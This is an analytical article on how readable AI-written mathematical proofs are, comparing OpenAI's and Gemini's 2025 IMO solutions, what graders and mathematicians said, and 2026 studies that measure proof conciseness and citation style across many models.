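| Sentences | 11 | 8 |
| Sentences with no subject or no main verb | 4 | 0 |
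| Heading | "Structure in non-identity case" | "Case 3", which also covers what follows |
| Separately stated lemma | none, but the result gets a marker | none |
| Self-reassurance | "So cannot.", "So indeed:" | none |
| Formulas | typed in plain characters, as in `r^n` | typeset |

OpenAI's passage drops articles, subjects and verbs, but it is still longer than Gemini's because it announces the goal, confirms the contradiction and states the result twice. A reader who gets lost can pick up the argument again at the announcement or the confirmation. Gemini's version is denser but easier to read, mainly because each sentence is grammatical.

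The passages also differ in how much they justify. Both solutions state that the prime also divides n. OpenAI's gives the reason, citing its earlier observation that f(n) divides nⁿ. Gemini's says only "Then q | n" (q divides n), and the reader must recall the same fact from the start of the solution. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a Lean community thread opened by Asher (2025), the mathematician Alex Meiburg contrasted machine proofs that are elegant but gloss over steps with ones that are explicit but awkward. The two passages show this contrast on a very small scale, although Gemini's omission does no harm.

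The proof doesn't need the prime to divide n. OpenAI's passage establishes that it does but never uses it. Gemini's passage does use it, in the sentence "This is impossible as q | n implies q | qⁿ". But q divides qⁿ whether or not it divides n, so Gemini gives an irrelevant fact as the reason. OpenAI's rougher phrase "r^n divisible by r" gives the correct one. Gemini makes the same slip a few paragraphs earlier, in the case where f equals 1 at every prime. Neither slip affects the proof's validity or gives a marker cause to deduct a point, but a student who trusts Gemini's wording could waste time looking for a connection that doesn't exist.

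The excerpt is too short to show how OpenAI's model writes in general, but readers of the other solutions described the same features. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* observed that most sentences were grammatically incomplete, and Ernest Davis, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, noticed regular muttered reassurances.

### The rest of Gemini's Problem 3

Gemini's full solution to the problem is easy to navigate. It has three parts, which classify the bonza functions, prove that c = 4 is large enough, and prove that no smaller constant works.

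The classification uses the set S of primes p for which f(p) > 1. Gemini's proof first shows that f(b) and b leave the same remainder on division by any prime in S. If S is infinite, f(b) − b is divisible by infinitely many primes, so f(b) = b for every b. If S is finite and not empty, let M be the product of its primes. Any prime q outside S has f(q) = 1, so q leaves remainder 1 on division by each prime in S, and hence by M. But if M > 2, any prime factor of M − 1 is outside S and lies strictly between 1 and M, so it cannot leave remainder 1 on division by M. A finite S must therefore be empty or {2}.

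If S is empty, f equals 1 everywhere, which leaves only the case S = {2}. In that case, every value of f is a power of 2, and f(n) = 1 for odd n. For an even n, the condition with a = n requires f(n) to divide bⁿ − 1 for every odd b, and in particular 3ⁿ − 1. If 2ᵏ is the largest power of 2 that divides n, then 2ᵏ⁺² is the largest that divides 3ⁿ − 1. So f(n) is at most 2ᵏ⁺², which is at most 4n.

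Gemini's proof is less direct. It minimises the power of 2 in bⁿ − 1 over all odd b by proving a lower limit that holds for every such b and then showing that b = 3 attains it. The bound on f(n) does not need the lower limit, because any single value of b gives an upper bound, so a human editor might have cut that step.

The final part gives a function that reaches the bound at n = 4, where its value is 16, four times n. The function equals 1 at odd numbers and 2 at all other even numbers. Gemini checks the bonza condition in three cases (a is odd, a is 4, and a is any other even number), each in a few lines.

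### Problem 4: two texts, one argument

Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it (a proper divisor is a divisor other than the number itself). The task is to find every possible first term. Every term must have at least three proper divisors, or the sequence ends. For example, 72 is a possible first term. Its three largest proper divisors are 36, 24 and 18, which add up to 78, and those of 78 are 39, 26 and 13, which also add up to 78, so every later term is 78. Starting from 60 gives 30 + 20 + 15 = 65, then 13 + 5 + 1 = 19, which is prime and ends the sequence, so 60 is not a possible first term.

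Gemini's solution has five steps, and the first two show that every term must be divisible by 6. The first step rules out odd terms, because an odd term leads to a smaller odd term and a sequence of positive whole numbers can't shrink forever. The second rules out even terms that are not divisible by 3, which also lead to smaller terms. This argument would fail if the sequence picked up a factor of 3 later, so Gemini states a separate lemma that the new term would then be odd, which the first step has already ruled out.

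For a multiple of 6, the smallest divisors are 1, 2 and 3, and the next one decides what happens. Gemini sorts the terms into three "regimes":

- In "Growth", the next divisor is 4 and the term grows by a factor of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12.
- In "Boost", it is 5 and the factor is 31/30. The next term is then odd, so this cannot occur in an endless sequence.
- In "Fixed Point", it is 6 and the term does not change.

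Each step of growth removes two factors of 2 and one factor of 3, so the sequence can't keep growing. It must eventually reach a fixed point, and working backwards shows that the possible first terms are 6 · 12ᴷ · J, where K is the number of growth steps and J is a positive whole number not divisible by 2 or 5. For example, a sequence starting at 72 = 6 · 12 grows once.

Epoch AI reports that both models follow the straightforward approach that people take to this problem. OpenAI's text differs in how it moves through the argument. The commenter who compared the solutions in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* found that it spends a long time "talking its way around in circles" but believed that it contained a valid proof. The complaint is about rambling, not circular reasoning. A proof that assumed what it set out to prove would have earned few marks.

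Gemini's headings and named regimes let a reader see the structure of the argument before checking it. The writing within the steps is less polished than the typesetting. Gemini sometimes ends a sentence after the condition and puts the consequence in the next one, as in "If aₙ were odd for some n.", "If 4|N." and, in Problem 3, "If n is even." It reduces parity arguments to "Odd+Even+Even = Odd". In the lemma, it introduces a divisor with "call it m₃" but never uses the name again. The letters A and B stand for regimes in one step and exponents in the next.

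Such fragments are common in lecture notes and student scripts, and they rarely obscure the meaning. But they make the contrast with OpenAI's model one of degree, at least at the level of the sentence. The two sets differ more consistently in layout. Gemini's solutions all have named divisions, and three of the five state their intermediate results before proving them:

| Gemini's solution | Pages, including the problem | Divisions | Results stated before their proofs |
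|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | three numbered sections | one lemma, one theorem |
| Problem 2 | 3 | five numbered sections | none |
| Problem 3 | 3 | three parts and a conclusion | three lemmas |
| Problem 4 | 2 | five steps | one lemma |
| Problem 5 | 3 | three cases and a conclusion | none |

### Geometry by calculation

The two models solved Problem 2 differently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on a smaller language model that solved the same five problems, describes OpenAI's solution as analytic, meaning that it relies on coordinates and equations, and Gemini's as more geometric. Gemini's overall plan is indeed more geometric, but much of the detail is calculation.

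A smaller circle with centre M and a larger circle with centre N cross at A and B. The problem constructs a point P such that the line AP bisects the angle MAN. This line meets the smaller circle again at E and the larger one again at F. The altitudes of triangle PMN meet at H. The contestant must prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F.

Gemini's proof finds the point of tangency. It adds a point V that makes AMVN a parallelogram, then shows that V lies on the circle through B, E and F, that V is equally far from E and F, and that the line VH is parallel to AP. Because V is equally far from E and F, the tangent at V is parallel to EF, which is part of the line AP, so VH must be that tangent. A reader who knows that V is the point of tangency can reconstruct much of the proof.

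To show that V is equally far from E and F, Gemini expands VE² using vectors and cosines. Most of the terms cancel after a few lines, leaving (R₂ − R₁)², where R₁ and R₂ are the radii. Gemini then writes that "a similar calculation" gives the same value for VF².

The result follows from a short argument about parallel lines. Since MA = ME, triangle AME has equal angles at A and E. AP bisects angle MAN, so the angle between AP and AN is equal to these two, and ME is parallel to AN. MV is also parallel to AN, because they are opposite sides of the parallelogram, so M, E and V lie on one line. Since ME = R₁ and MV = AN = R₂, VE is R₂ − R₁. Similarly, N, V and F lie on one line, with NF = R₂ and NV = R₁, so VF is also R₂ − R₁.

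A reader could check each line of Gemini's calculation without noticing that M, E and V lie on a line. The calculation is legible, but it has less explanatory value than the geometric argument, regardless of headings and typesetting.

Gemini does better on Problem 5. In this game, Alice and Bazza take turns choosing nonnegative numbers. On turn n, Alice must keep the sum of all the numbers so far at or below λn, for a fixed positive λ, and Bazza must keep the sum of their squares at or below n. A player who cannot move loses. Alice can force a win if λ > 1/√2, Bazza can if λ < 1/√2, and neither can if λ = 1/√2.

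Gemini labels each strategy, much as a programmer names a function. Under "B-MaxQ", Bazza always raises the sum of squares, Q, to its limit. The squares of the two numbers in each round then add up to 2, so the numbers add up to at least √2. Alice's limit on the sum of the numbers rises by only 2λ per round, which is less than √2 when λ is below 1/√2, so Alice eventually has no legal move. Under "A-Spike-K", Alice plays 0 until turn 2K − 1 and then plays the largest number allowed. Each label sums up its strategy memorably, though not in textbook English, and Gemini can reuse "B-MaxQ" in the drawn case without describing it again.

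### What is not known about editing and prompts

Neither company has published the prompts that produced these solutions. It is also not known whether a person or a second model edited or rewrote either set. A commenter in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raised this question about Gemini's text and guessed that it was the model's unedited output.

Gemini's document contains some evidence for that guess. A careful editor would probably have fixed the unused name m₃, the unnecessary reasons in Problem 3 and the sentences that break off after "if". The layout also switches between sections, parts, steps and cases from problem to problem, which suggests that nobody imposed a common format. None of this rules out light editing or an automatic conversion into typeset form. The apology for the style of OpenAI's set makes a thorough rewrite unlikely, though it doesn't rule out smaller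 changes.

The prompts could have affected the models' methods of proof as well as their prose. According to the same thread, other researchers had the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro solve some of these problems after adding a line to the prompt that suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Those are the two problems on which readers reported that OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think used different methods. One commenter had the impression that both companies denied giving such hints, but without the prompts, it isn't possible to tell how far each model chose its own method.

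Google gave Gemini access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions and put general advice on approaching IMO problems in its instructions, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Noam Brown said in a post quoted there that OpenAI's model did not retrieve documents during the test. Gemini therefore had examples of finished solutions to consult, while OpenAI's model had only what it had learned in training. This may explain part of the difference in style, but the published solutions alone can't show how much.

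## What graders and mathematicians said after reading the proofs

Few people have said publicly what the AI-generated proofs were like to read. Most who did were more interested in the score or the mathematics, and almost all knew which system had written the proof they were reading.

### AlphaProof's readers

Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who marked AlphaProof's scripts in 2024, are both former IMO gold medallists. Google DeepMind chose one sentence from Gowers for its announcement, in which he praised the program for finding "a non-obvious construction like this". The announcement did not identify the construction, which may be the function with two different sums that Problem 6 requires. Gowers was praising an idea, so the comment doesn't show whether he enjoyed reading the proof. In posts on X, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad*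 (2024), he discussed speed and usefulness, and thought that students given as much time as AlphaProof would also have scored higher.

Lean had already checked AlphaProof's arguments, so the two markers, Gowers and Myers, only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem and that the answer was right. AlphaProof's full marks are therefore not evidence that either marker found the tactics readable, or even read them all.

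Myers was certainly able to read AlphaProof's scripts. He had written his own Lean solutions to the same three problems by following official solutions, two before the contest and one during it. In the chat thread that Wieser opened, Myers objected to people laughing at the apparently useless steps. He argued that if the system used them to gain thinking time, they might show where it predicted difficulty and would deserve study. This is a reason to read the scripts as evidence about AlphaProof rather than to learn mathematics.

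Other Lean users in the thread were blunter. Floris van Doorn, who picked out the strange expression for u(−a), called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing", though he had read only the first few lines of each. He could not, for instance, interpret a dot in the middle of a function definition. Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, replied that he had recently asked the forum the same question, so the notation evidently confused experienced Lean users too.

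Van Doorn also thought that a student who opened a solution with an induction on the number 12 would get full marks, because IMO markers forgive irrelevant or wrong remarks as long as the right argument is there too. Kevin Lacker agreed about the mark but pointed out that the step isn't wrong, only needlessly complicated. He added that developers of a practical tool might want to optimise for something besides correctness. Bhavik Mehta, one of the Lean experts who advised DeepMind, linked to an account of how coordinators had marked Problem 3 that year and remarked that some of the human attempts "were just as nonsense".

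The mathematician Kim Morrison was excited by the result but a little worried about "whether future AI and human mathematicians will find each other mutually comprehensible". Some people in the thread wanted to read the scripts closely, but in a tidier form than the published one. Martin Dvořák asked for AlphaProof's own proofs with normal spacing and symbols and no other changes. David Renshaw made a video going through the solution to Problem 2, using what he described as a heavily cleaned-up version.

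The main criticism of the mathematics in Problem 6 comes from one reader, Greg Burnham. He wrote in an essay that he found nothing general about f in the script, and he also wrote Epoch AI's later remark that the solution wasn't very insightful. His criticism is well informed, since he compared the script with a human solution. He also credited AlphaProof with a good argument on Problem 2 and admitted that he distrusted his own reaction to such an impressive result. If Gowers did have the example function in mind, he and Burnham don't contradict each other, because Burnham was criticising the other half of the proof, which establishes the bound.

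### The graders' verdict on Gemini

Google, which built Gemini, published the best-known judgement of how readable a machine's proofs are. In its 2025 announcement, Luong and Lockhart quoted Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, as saying that graders had found Gemini's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

Dolinar was passing on other people's impressions. He didn't say how many graders had read the solutions, or whether each grader had read all five. "Most of them" implies that at least one solution was harder to follow. Problem 2, which uses vectors and cosines, is a reasonable guess, but nobody has confirmed it.

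Google noted that the IMO had confirmed the solutions as complete and correct but had not validated the system or process behind them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar says that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including whether any human was involved. This is a serious gap when judging style, because if someone had tidied Gemini's solutions before submitting them, the graders would have been praising that person's work as well as the model's.

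People who were at the contest also disagree about what "graded" meant in 2025. Luong and Lockhart wrote that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped to set and grade the problems objects to such language and calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". At a dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company took laptops to graders and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. The volunteer argues that consulting a couple of graders is very different from marking through channels endorsed by the people in charge of the problems and the coordination. A coordinator described the same scene in a forum thread and added that coordinators normally also consult one another to keep their marks consistent.

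Neither of them named the company with the laptops. Marcus and Davis (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, describe a more orderly process for Google, in which the IMO supervised the model's run and graded its answers. Dolinar's disclaimer makes the supervision doubtful, but several companies were seeking marks that week, and some may have had better arrangements than others. A grader who reads a solution at a party can still say whether it seemed clear, but that impression is worth less than one from a grader who had to defend a mark to colleagues.

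Coordinators are also unusual readers. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), by Evan Chen, who posts as vEnhance, describes his work as a coordinator in both years. Before they see any student's script, the coordinators for a problem solve it themselves, discuss the possible solutions and write the marking scheme. In 2024, Chen read scripts from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning. In 2025, he read about 100 scripts at his table for the problem about bonza functions. They were in languages including Bulgarian, Persian, Mongolian and Vietnamese, and the handwriting was often a bigger obstacle than the language.

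A grader who has read a hundred handwritten scripts on a problem knows the official proof, its usual variations and the common mistakes, and is likely to find a typeset solution in English with numbered steps very clear. A student who had never seen the problem might find the same solution much harder to follow. Dolinar's report is good evidence that experts could check Gemini's solutions comfortably, but weak evidence of how well anyone could learn from them.

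Chen's account also shows that coordinators on the bonza problem needed to know whether a student was claiming something for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes, which could be hard to make out. OpenAI's clipped passage on the same problem leaves out verbs but states explicitly that its claim covers every odd prime. A coordinator may well care more about that than about grammar. Chen was impressed by the progress of language models since 2024 and urged people to read the problems and solutions for themselves, but he didn't comment on how the models wrote.

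Clear writing saves graders time. A commenter in the coordinator's thread, apparently a former reserve for an IMO team, said that coordinators can quickly mark a clean, accurate answer that follows the expected proof. If the proof is messy and non-standard, they have to work through it to find out whether it is valid, and if part of it is missing, they need a consistent rule for how many points to deduct. The commenter was talking about marking in general and had not yet seen the machine solutions. Chen's experience is consistent with this. He thought the bonza problem was the cleanest of the 2025 problems to coordinate, and nearly all the correct solutions to it passed through the same milestones.

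But a clean proof can take an unusual route, as Gemini's did on Problem 1. OpenAI's proof was less tidy but seems to have taken the route most people would. The commenter's rule doesn't settle which proof would take longer to mark, and neither company has released marking times.

### Readers who compared the two sets

OpenAI did not have the IMO grade its 2025 solutions. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and that the scores became final once all three agreed. OpenAI announced the marks but included no comments from the graders on the writing. No panel is known to have marked both companies' solutions or rated the two sets for clarity.

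The existing comparisons come from people who read the published files on their own initiative. Marcus and Davis wrote the most complete one. Colin Fraser posted a short reaction on social media, and two people in the coordinator's thread described what they had looked at. Burnham discussed both sets for Epoch AI.

| Reader | What they compared | On OpenAI's writing | On Gemini's writing |
|---|---|---|---|
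| Marcus and Davis | both sets, with details on Problems 1, 2 and 4 | like an unpractised speaker thinking aloud | smooth and elegant |
| Colin Fraser | one problem in both versions | "impenetrable" | good, though "kind of hard to read" |
| First forum commenter | some of both sets | weird, but still ordinary mathematical language | neat layout, polished English |
| Second forum commenter | Problems 1, 4 and 5 | valid but wordy, with a rambling Problem 4 | valid but wordy, with a neater Problem 1 |
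| Epoch AI | both sets, problem by problem | "oddly telegraphic" | no general comment |

Every reader who compared the style of the OpenAI and Gemini proofs preferred Gemini's, but they disagreed about how much the difference mattered. Fraser could not get through the OpenAI version. The second forum commenter thought that all the solutions they had read, from both companies, would most likely earn 7 points. Burnham suspected that OpenAI's phrasing was "not too significant", because the underlying logic was just what a person would write.

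Some of this disagreement probably comes from people reading different proofs. Marcus and Davis found the largest difference on Problem 2, the geometry problem, where OpenAI's model turned the whole question into algebra and needed more than 300 lines of manipulation. The second forum commenter, whose verdict was much milder, skipped that problem because they dislike reading geometry solutions. Fraser didn't say which problem he had read.

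The readers also judged the proofs by different standards, so their conclusions can both be right. Burnham was looking for signs of new mathematical ability. He considered Problem 2 a grind for humans and reported that both models ground through it. Marcus and Davis assessed how good each answer was as mathematics for someone else to read. They judged three of OpenAI's five answers, to Problems 1, 2 and 4, significantly worse than Gemini's, and concluded that OpenAI's model would not be "a very effective expositor of mathematical results".

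Marcus and Davis are better qualified for this comparison than most. Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who came sixth in the US olympiad as a high-school student, and both say they have no affiliation with Google, OpenAI or the IMO. In the same article, however, they criticise OpenAI for announcing its result before the celebrations had ended and praise DeepMind's record of working with mathematicians. They knew whose proofs they were reading, so these opinions probably affected their view of the prose somewhat.

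Their description of Gemini's proofs is a little generous. They write that the proofs could go into a journal article or a textbook "with little or no editing" and call the solution to Problem 2 Euclid-style. They overlook the broken-off sentences and the calculation with cosines.

They thought OpenAI's model should not lose points for its "scratchy" writing, since IMO judges accept many human scripts that are far less polished than Gemini's and quite possibly some that are as rough as OpenAI's. Chen has spent evenings reading illegible handwriting, which makes this plausible.

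OpenAI's proofs were in plain text, so anyone who found them impenetrable was reacting to the typed-out formulas as well as the sentences, and possibly more to the formulas. The formatting alone also reveals whose proofs they are. A blind comparison would have required typesetting both sets the same way, removing the companies' names, and finding readers who hadn't already seen the proofs.

The best-known mathematicians who commented that summer discussed what the scores meant, not how the proofs were written. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London doubted that success on IMO problems would lead directly to progress in research. Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose developers had not disclosed their methods before the contest.

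### Publicly available models in 2025

Marcus and Davis called OpenAI's style strange compared with that of the language models people could already use. They wrote that every earlier model had produced proofs in the same smooth style as Gemini Deep Think, "whether correct or incorrect", and that the worst one could say of these proofs was that they were sometimes verbose.

Many of those smooth proofs were wrong, so polish was a poor sign of correctness in July 2025. In MathArena's test on the 2025 problems, the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points out of 42, and none of the others averaged more than 7. OpenAI's experimental model scored 35, though it wrote worse prose than any of them if Marcus and Davis are right.

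MathArena's judges also read a favourable selection of the models' work. According to Epoch AI, each model produced 32 attempts at a time and judged them in a knockout tournament, and the judges marked only the winner. On two problems where Gemini 2.5 Pro earned substantial partial credit, MathArena attributed the missing marks to "relatively minor logical issues", which better presentation would not have fixed.

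Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, later examined the publicly released version of Deep Think, not the one used at the olympiad. The evaluation found that the model had become better at using background knowledge and might take a more conceptual approach to geometry, which agrees with what readers noticed about the two solutions to Problem 2. It also found limited creativity and occasional trouble with citations. Faulty citations would matter little in most olympiad solutions, which rely on a few standard theorems, but they would make a longer proof harder to check because the reader has to look up the source to see whether it supports the step.

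The contrast between smooth wrong proofs and a rough correct one belongs to 2025. It no longer describes the leading systems on olympiad problems.

### The perfect scores of 2026

No grader appears to have commented publicly on the style of the 2026 perfect-score solutions. The press coverage is about the scores, and most of it relies on what the companies said. Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) attributes both results to statements by Huawei and Xiaohongshu. In InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Xiaohongshu describes its result as the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's official assessment. Huawei says that its system, Celia, showed broad problem-solving ability across several areas of mathematics. Neither statement includes a comment like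 Dolinar's on Gemini. On LinkedIn, Deedy Das announced the results of his own test as marks out of 42, which don't describe the writing either.

Beckett Bradford remarked that the newer solutions take circuitous routes. This is the closest thing to a reader's verdict on them, though it concerns the choice of argument more than the wording. Bradford is a high-school student, and so much closer to the contestants than a coordinator is.

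The graders' silence is weak evidence either way. A coordinator who deducts marks has to justify the decision to a team leader, but a solution that earns 7 needs no explanation, even if it was tedious to read. Outside readers with enough computing power may eventually be able to generate and judge one system's solutions themselves. Richard Chen reported in July 2026 that RedNote intended to release dots-note-3.0 openly "in the near future".

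## Measurements of style across many machine proofs

The people who commented on the 2024 and 2025 proofs had each read only a handful of them. Three studies from 2026 instead count features across hundreds or thousands of machine proofs. Readers' loyalties don't affect these counts, but the results depend heavily on which features the researchers chose to count.

### ProofRank

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems at high-school level. Every problem has a definite answer, usually a number, which makes wrong solutions easier to catch. The 13 models in the main comparison had to give both the answer and a full proof. One of them, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B, also checked the solutions by comparing each final answer with the known one and then judging whether each step followed from earlier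 ones. On a sample of 200 solutions, it was right 93.5% of the time, and most of its mistakes were accepting solutions with a missing step.

ProofRank compares two models on a problem only when both solved it. Without this rule, wrong proofs would score well, because it is easy to write a short, simple proof by leaving out the hard part. When Petrov and colleagues included wrong solutions, the five most accurate models scored lower on 18 of 20 measurements and the other eight scored higher on 26 of 32.

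The benchmark rates each proof on conciseness, computational ease (how far it avoids brute calculation and long lists of cases) and cognitive simplicity (how easy its ideas are to follow). It also measures how much a model's solutions to the same problem vary and whether the model can use a particular method when asked.

Plain length would be a poor measure of conciseness, since some problems need long proofs. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B shorten each proof as much as possible without changing its logic. They then divided the number of English words in the original by the number in the shortened version. The result is the compressibility ratio. Take this wordy proof:

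> We want to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. Let x and y be even. By definition, x = 2m and y = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. Therefore x + y = 2(m + n), which is even, as we set out to show.

Leaving out the formulas and single letters, it has 35 words. The same argument fits into ten:

> Let x = 2m and y = 2n for whole numbers m and n. Then x + y = 2(m + n), which is even.

The ratio is 35/10 = 3.5. The extra words state the goal, refer to a definition and repeat the conclusion. None of them are wrong, and some might help a beginner, but they accumulate over several pages.

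Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions had an average ratio of 3.51, the highest of the 13 models. The table gives the ratio for seven of the models and shows how their accuracy changed when the researchers asked for shorter proofs. Accuracy is the share of problems on which a model's solution passed both checks.

| Model | Accuracy | Compressibility ratio | Accuracy change, mild request for brevity | Accuracy change, strong request |
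|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | −5.5 points | −31.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | −0.1 | −9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | −7.9 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 2.90 | −7.9 | −19.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | +1.0 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 2.39 | +3.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | +2.7 | −0.2 |

### How large the differences are

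To rank the models, ProofRank turns its results into contests between pairs of proofs. On conciseness, the proof with the lower ratio wins, unless the two ratios are within 10% of each other, which is a tie. For computational ease and cognitive simplicity, GPT-OSS-120B reads both proofs and picks a winner. A Bradley-Terry model then gives each AI model a strength β, chosen so that the strengths fit the observed wins as well as possible. Apart from a correction for the judge's tendency to favour whichever proof it reads first, the chance that model A beats model B is

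> 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The published rating is 1200 + 400β. On cognitive simplicity, the highest and lowest of the 13 models are 242 points apart, so their strengths differ by 242/400 = 0.605. The formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.605), or about 0.65. The judge would therefore prefer the top model's proof to the bottom model's about 65% of the time. (Chess ratings look similar but use powers of ten, so a 242-point gap between chess players means about 80%.)

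DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 1,800 points on conciseness, so it wins 99% of their comparisons. The models' arguments are about equally hard to follow, as far as the judge can tell, but the amount of padding varies greatly.

People agree much less about padding than the 99% suggests. Three of the study's authors and an outsider with IMO-level experience compared pairs of proofs. They agreed more than 80% of the time on computational ease and cognitive simplicity, but only 58% of the time on conciseness, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. For one problem about divisors, an annotator found GLM-5's solution wordier because it restated the problem and gave the same quantity three different names. Another found Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution wordier because it was full of filler sentences. The compressibility ratio settles such disputes by definition. It also depends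 on the model used for shortening. A second one cut more aggressively, though the ranking of the proof-writing models hardly changed.

Accuracy is a poor predictor of most of these qualities. The three most accurate models hold the top rating on four of the five measures, but among the other models, ratings follow accuracy less closely. Qwen3.5-397B solved the fewest problems of the 13 and still did well on computational ease, apparently because it avoids brute calculation in geometry. Across all 13, the rank correlation with accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.4 for every measure except the ability to use a requested method, where it is 0.89. A high correlation is expected there because an attempt counts only if it is correct. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show that better solvers write better proofs.

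The study also grouped solutions by method, using human solutions from the forum Art of Problem Solving and official sources. On average, 24% of the correct machine solutions matched none of the human groups. Many of these were in geometry, where models often used coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers, much as OpenAI's model did on Problem 2 in 2025. Others were in number theory and used obscure results from the literature. The collection of human solutions is incomplete, so an unmatched method isn't necessarily new. Conversely, 31% of the human solutions matched no machine solution.

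### Conventional prose and economy

Readers in 2025 praised Gemini Deep Think for its polished English. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model from the same company, writes in full sentences under numbered headings, but its proofs are the most padded in the study. On a problem about an 11-sided polygon, it made the same calculation as Gemini 3 Flash but used 987 words where Flash used 491. Two annotators judged the longer proof wordier but saw no difference in elegance, insight, difficulty or amount of calculation. Elsewhere, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes that a maximum is "securely achieved" and ends with "All solutions hold perfectly without error."

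Proofs written in fragments can still be padded, as OpenAI's clipped passage on the bonza problem was. Evan Chen's solution notes show that full sentences can be very economical, so a model doesn't have to choose between writing in full sentences and being concise.

The compressibility ratio may make them look more opposed than they are. Dropping articles and verbs doesn't change the logic of a proof, so a tool instructed to cut as much as possible could remove them as padding. A model that wrote in fragments would then score well for conciseness. ProofRank doesn't measure grammar separately, so its ratings can't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol leave out filler or write in fragments.

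A wordier proof can also be the better explanation. One problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. Placing rooks on all 4 · 2025 − 4 = 8,096 border squares satisfies the condition. Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gave a neat proof that no arrangement can have more. An interior rook must be the first or last in its row or column, since otherwise it would attack four others. The border square at that end of the row or column must then be empty. Two interior rooks can't share the same empty border square in this way, because only one rook can be, say, the leftmost in its row. There are therefore at least as many empty border squares as interior rooks, so the total can't exceed 8,096.

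Gemini 3 Flash proved the same bound in fewer words, by defining several overlapping sets of rooks and adding and subtracting their sizes. Both annotators judged Step-3.5-Flash's proof wordier, but also more elegant, more insightful, simpler in its ideas and less dependent on calculation. Across all the human judgements in the sample, conciseness had almost no correlation with the other qualities.

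### What asking for brevity cost

Models write shorter proofs when prompted to, but their accuracy falls. A mild instruction raised the median model's conciseness rating by 634 points, with a median accuracy loss of 5.5 percentage points. A strong one raised the rating by 1,114 points, with a median loss of 10.9. Petrov and colleagues found that models skipped hard steps or asserted them without justification to keep proofs short.

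The loss in points varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 became much more concise under the mild instruction and lost almost no points. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 31.7 points under the strong one, the worst result in the study. Its proofs had little padding to begin with, so further cuts may have removed parts of the argument. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.7 Flash had plenty of padding and still lost 19.9 points. The checker may also explain part of the loss, since it counted as failures some gaps that an expert could fill.

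Other requests reduced scores less. The median model lost 2.3 points when asked for less calculation and 1.8 when asked for an easier proof, although the second request hardly changed the proofs. The models ranked in roughly the same order under most of the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the least concise even when all the models were given the same instructions to be brief.

### Euclid's propositions, proved again

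Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, compared the arguments in machine and human proofs rather than wording features such as padding. They had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a short list of definitions, postulates (such as the right to draw a line between two points) and common notions (such as "things equal to the same thing are equal to each other"). A proof could use these foundations and any earlier proposition. The human baseline was Thomas Heath's English translation, from a dataset that lists each proof's references.

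Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models were not given Heath's proofs, though their training data very probably included them. An AI judge classified each proof by comparing it with Heath's, and two mathematically trained authors checked every suspected error and a sample of the proofs classified as taking a different route. Opus made 26 confirmed errors in 1,395 proofs and corrected them all on a further attempt. The judge found no errors in the two newer models' proofs.

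The main measure is the overlap between two proofs' citations, which is the number of sources they share divided by the number that either uses. If one proof cites Propositions 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four, for an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and about 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up" and suggest that it may help explain why people find machine proofs hard to read.

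| Author | Citations in all | Share to foundations | Mean words per proof | Proofs by a different route from Heath's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 1,889 | 13% | 314 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (mean of three runs) | about 3,575 | about 40% | 568 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | over 4,900 | 40% | 702 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | over 4,900 | 47% | 375 | 35% |

The 0.68 is limited evidence because it comes from comparing a model with itself, whereas the 0.37 comes from comparing it with someone else. Two human authors who rewrote the *Elements* independently would also disagree about what to cite, and the study gives no figure for how much. The runs by other models still support the main finding, since the models were generally closer to one another than to Heath.

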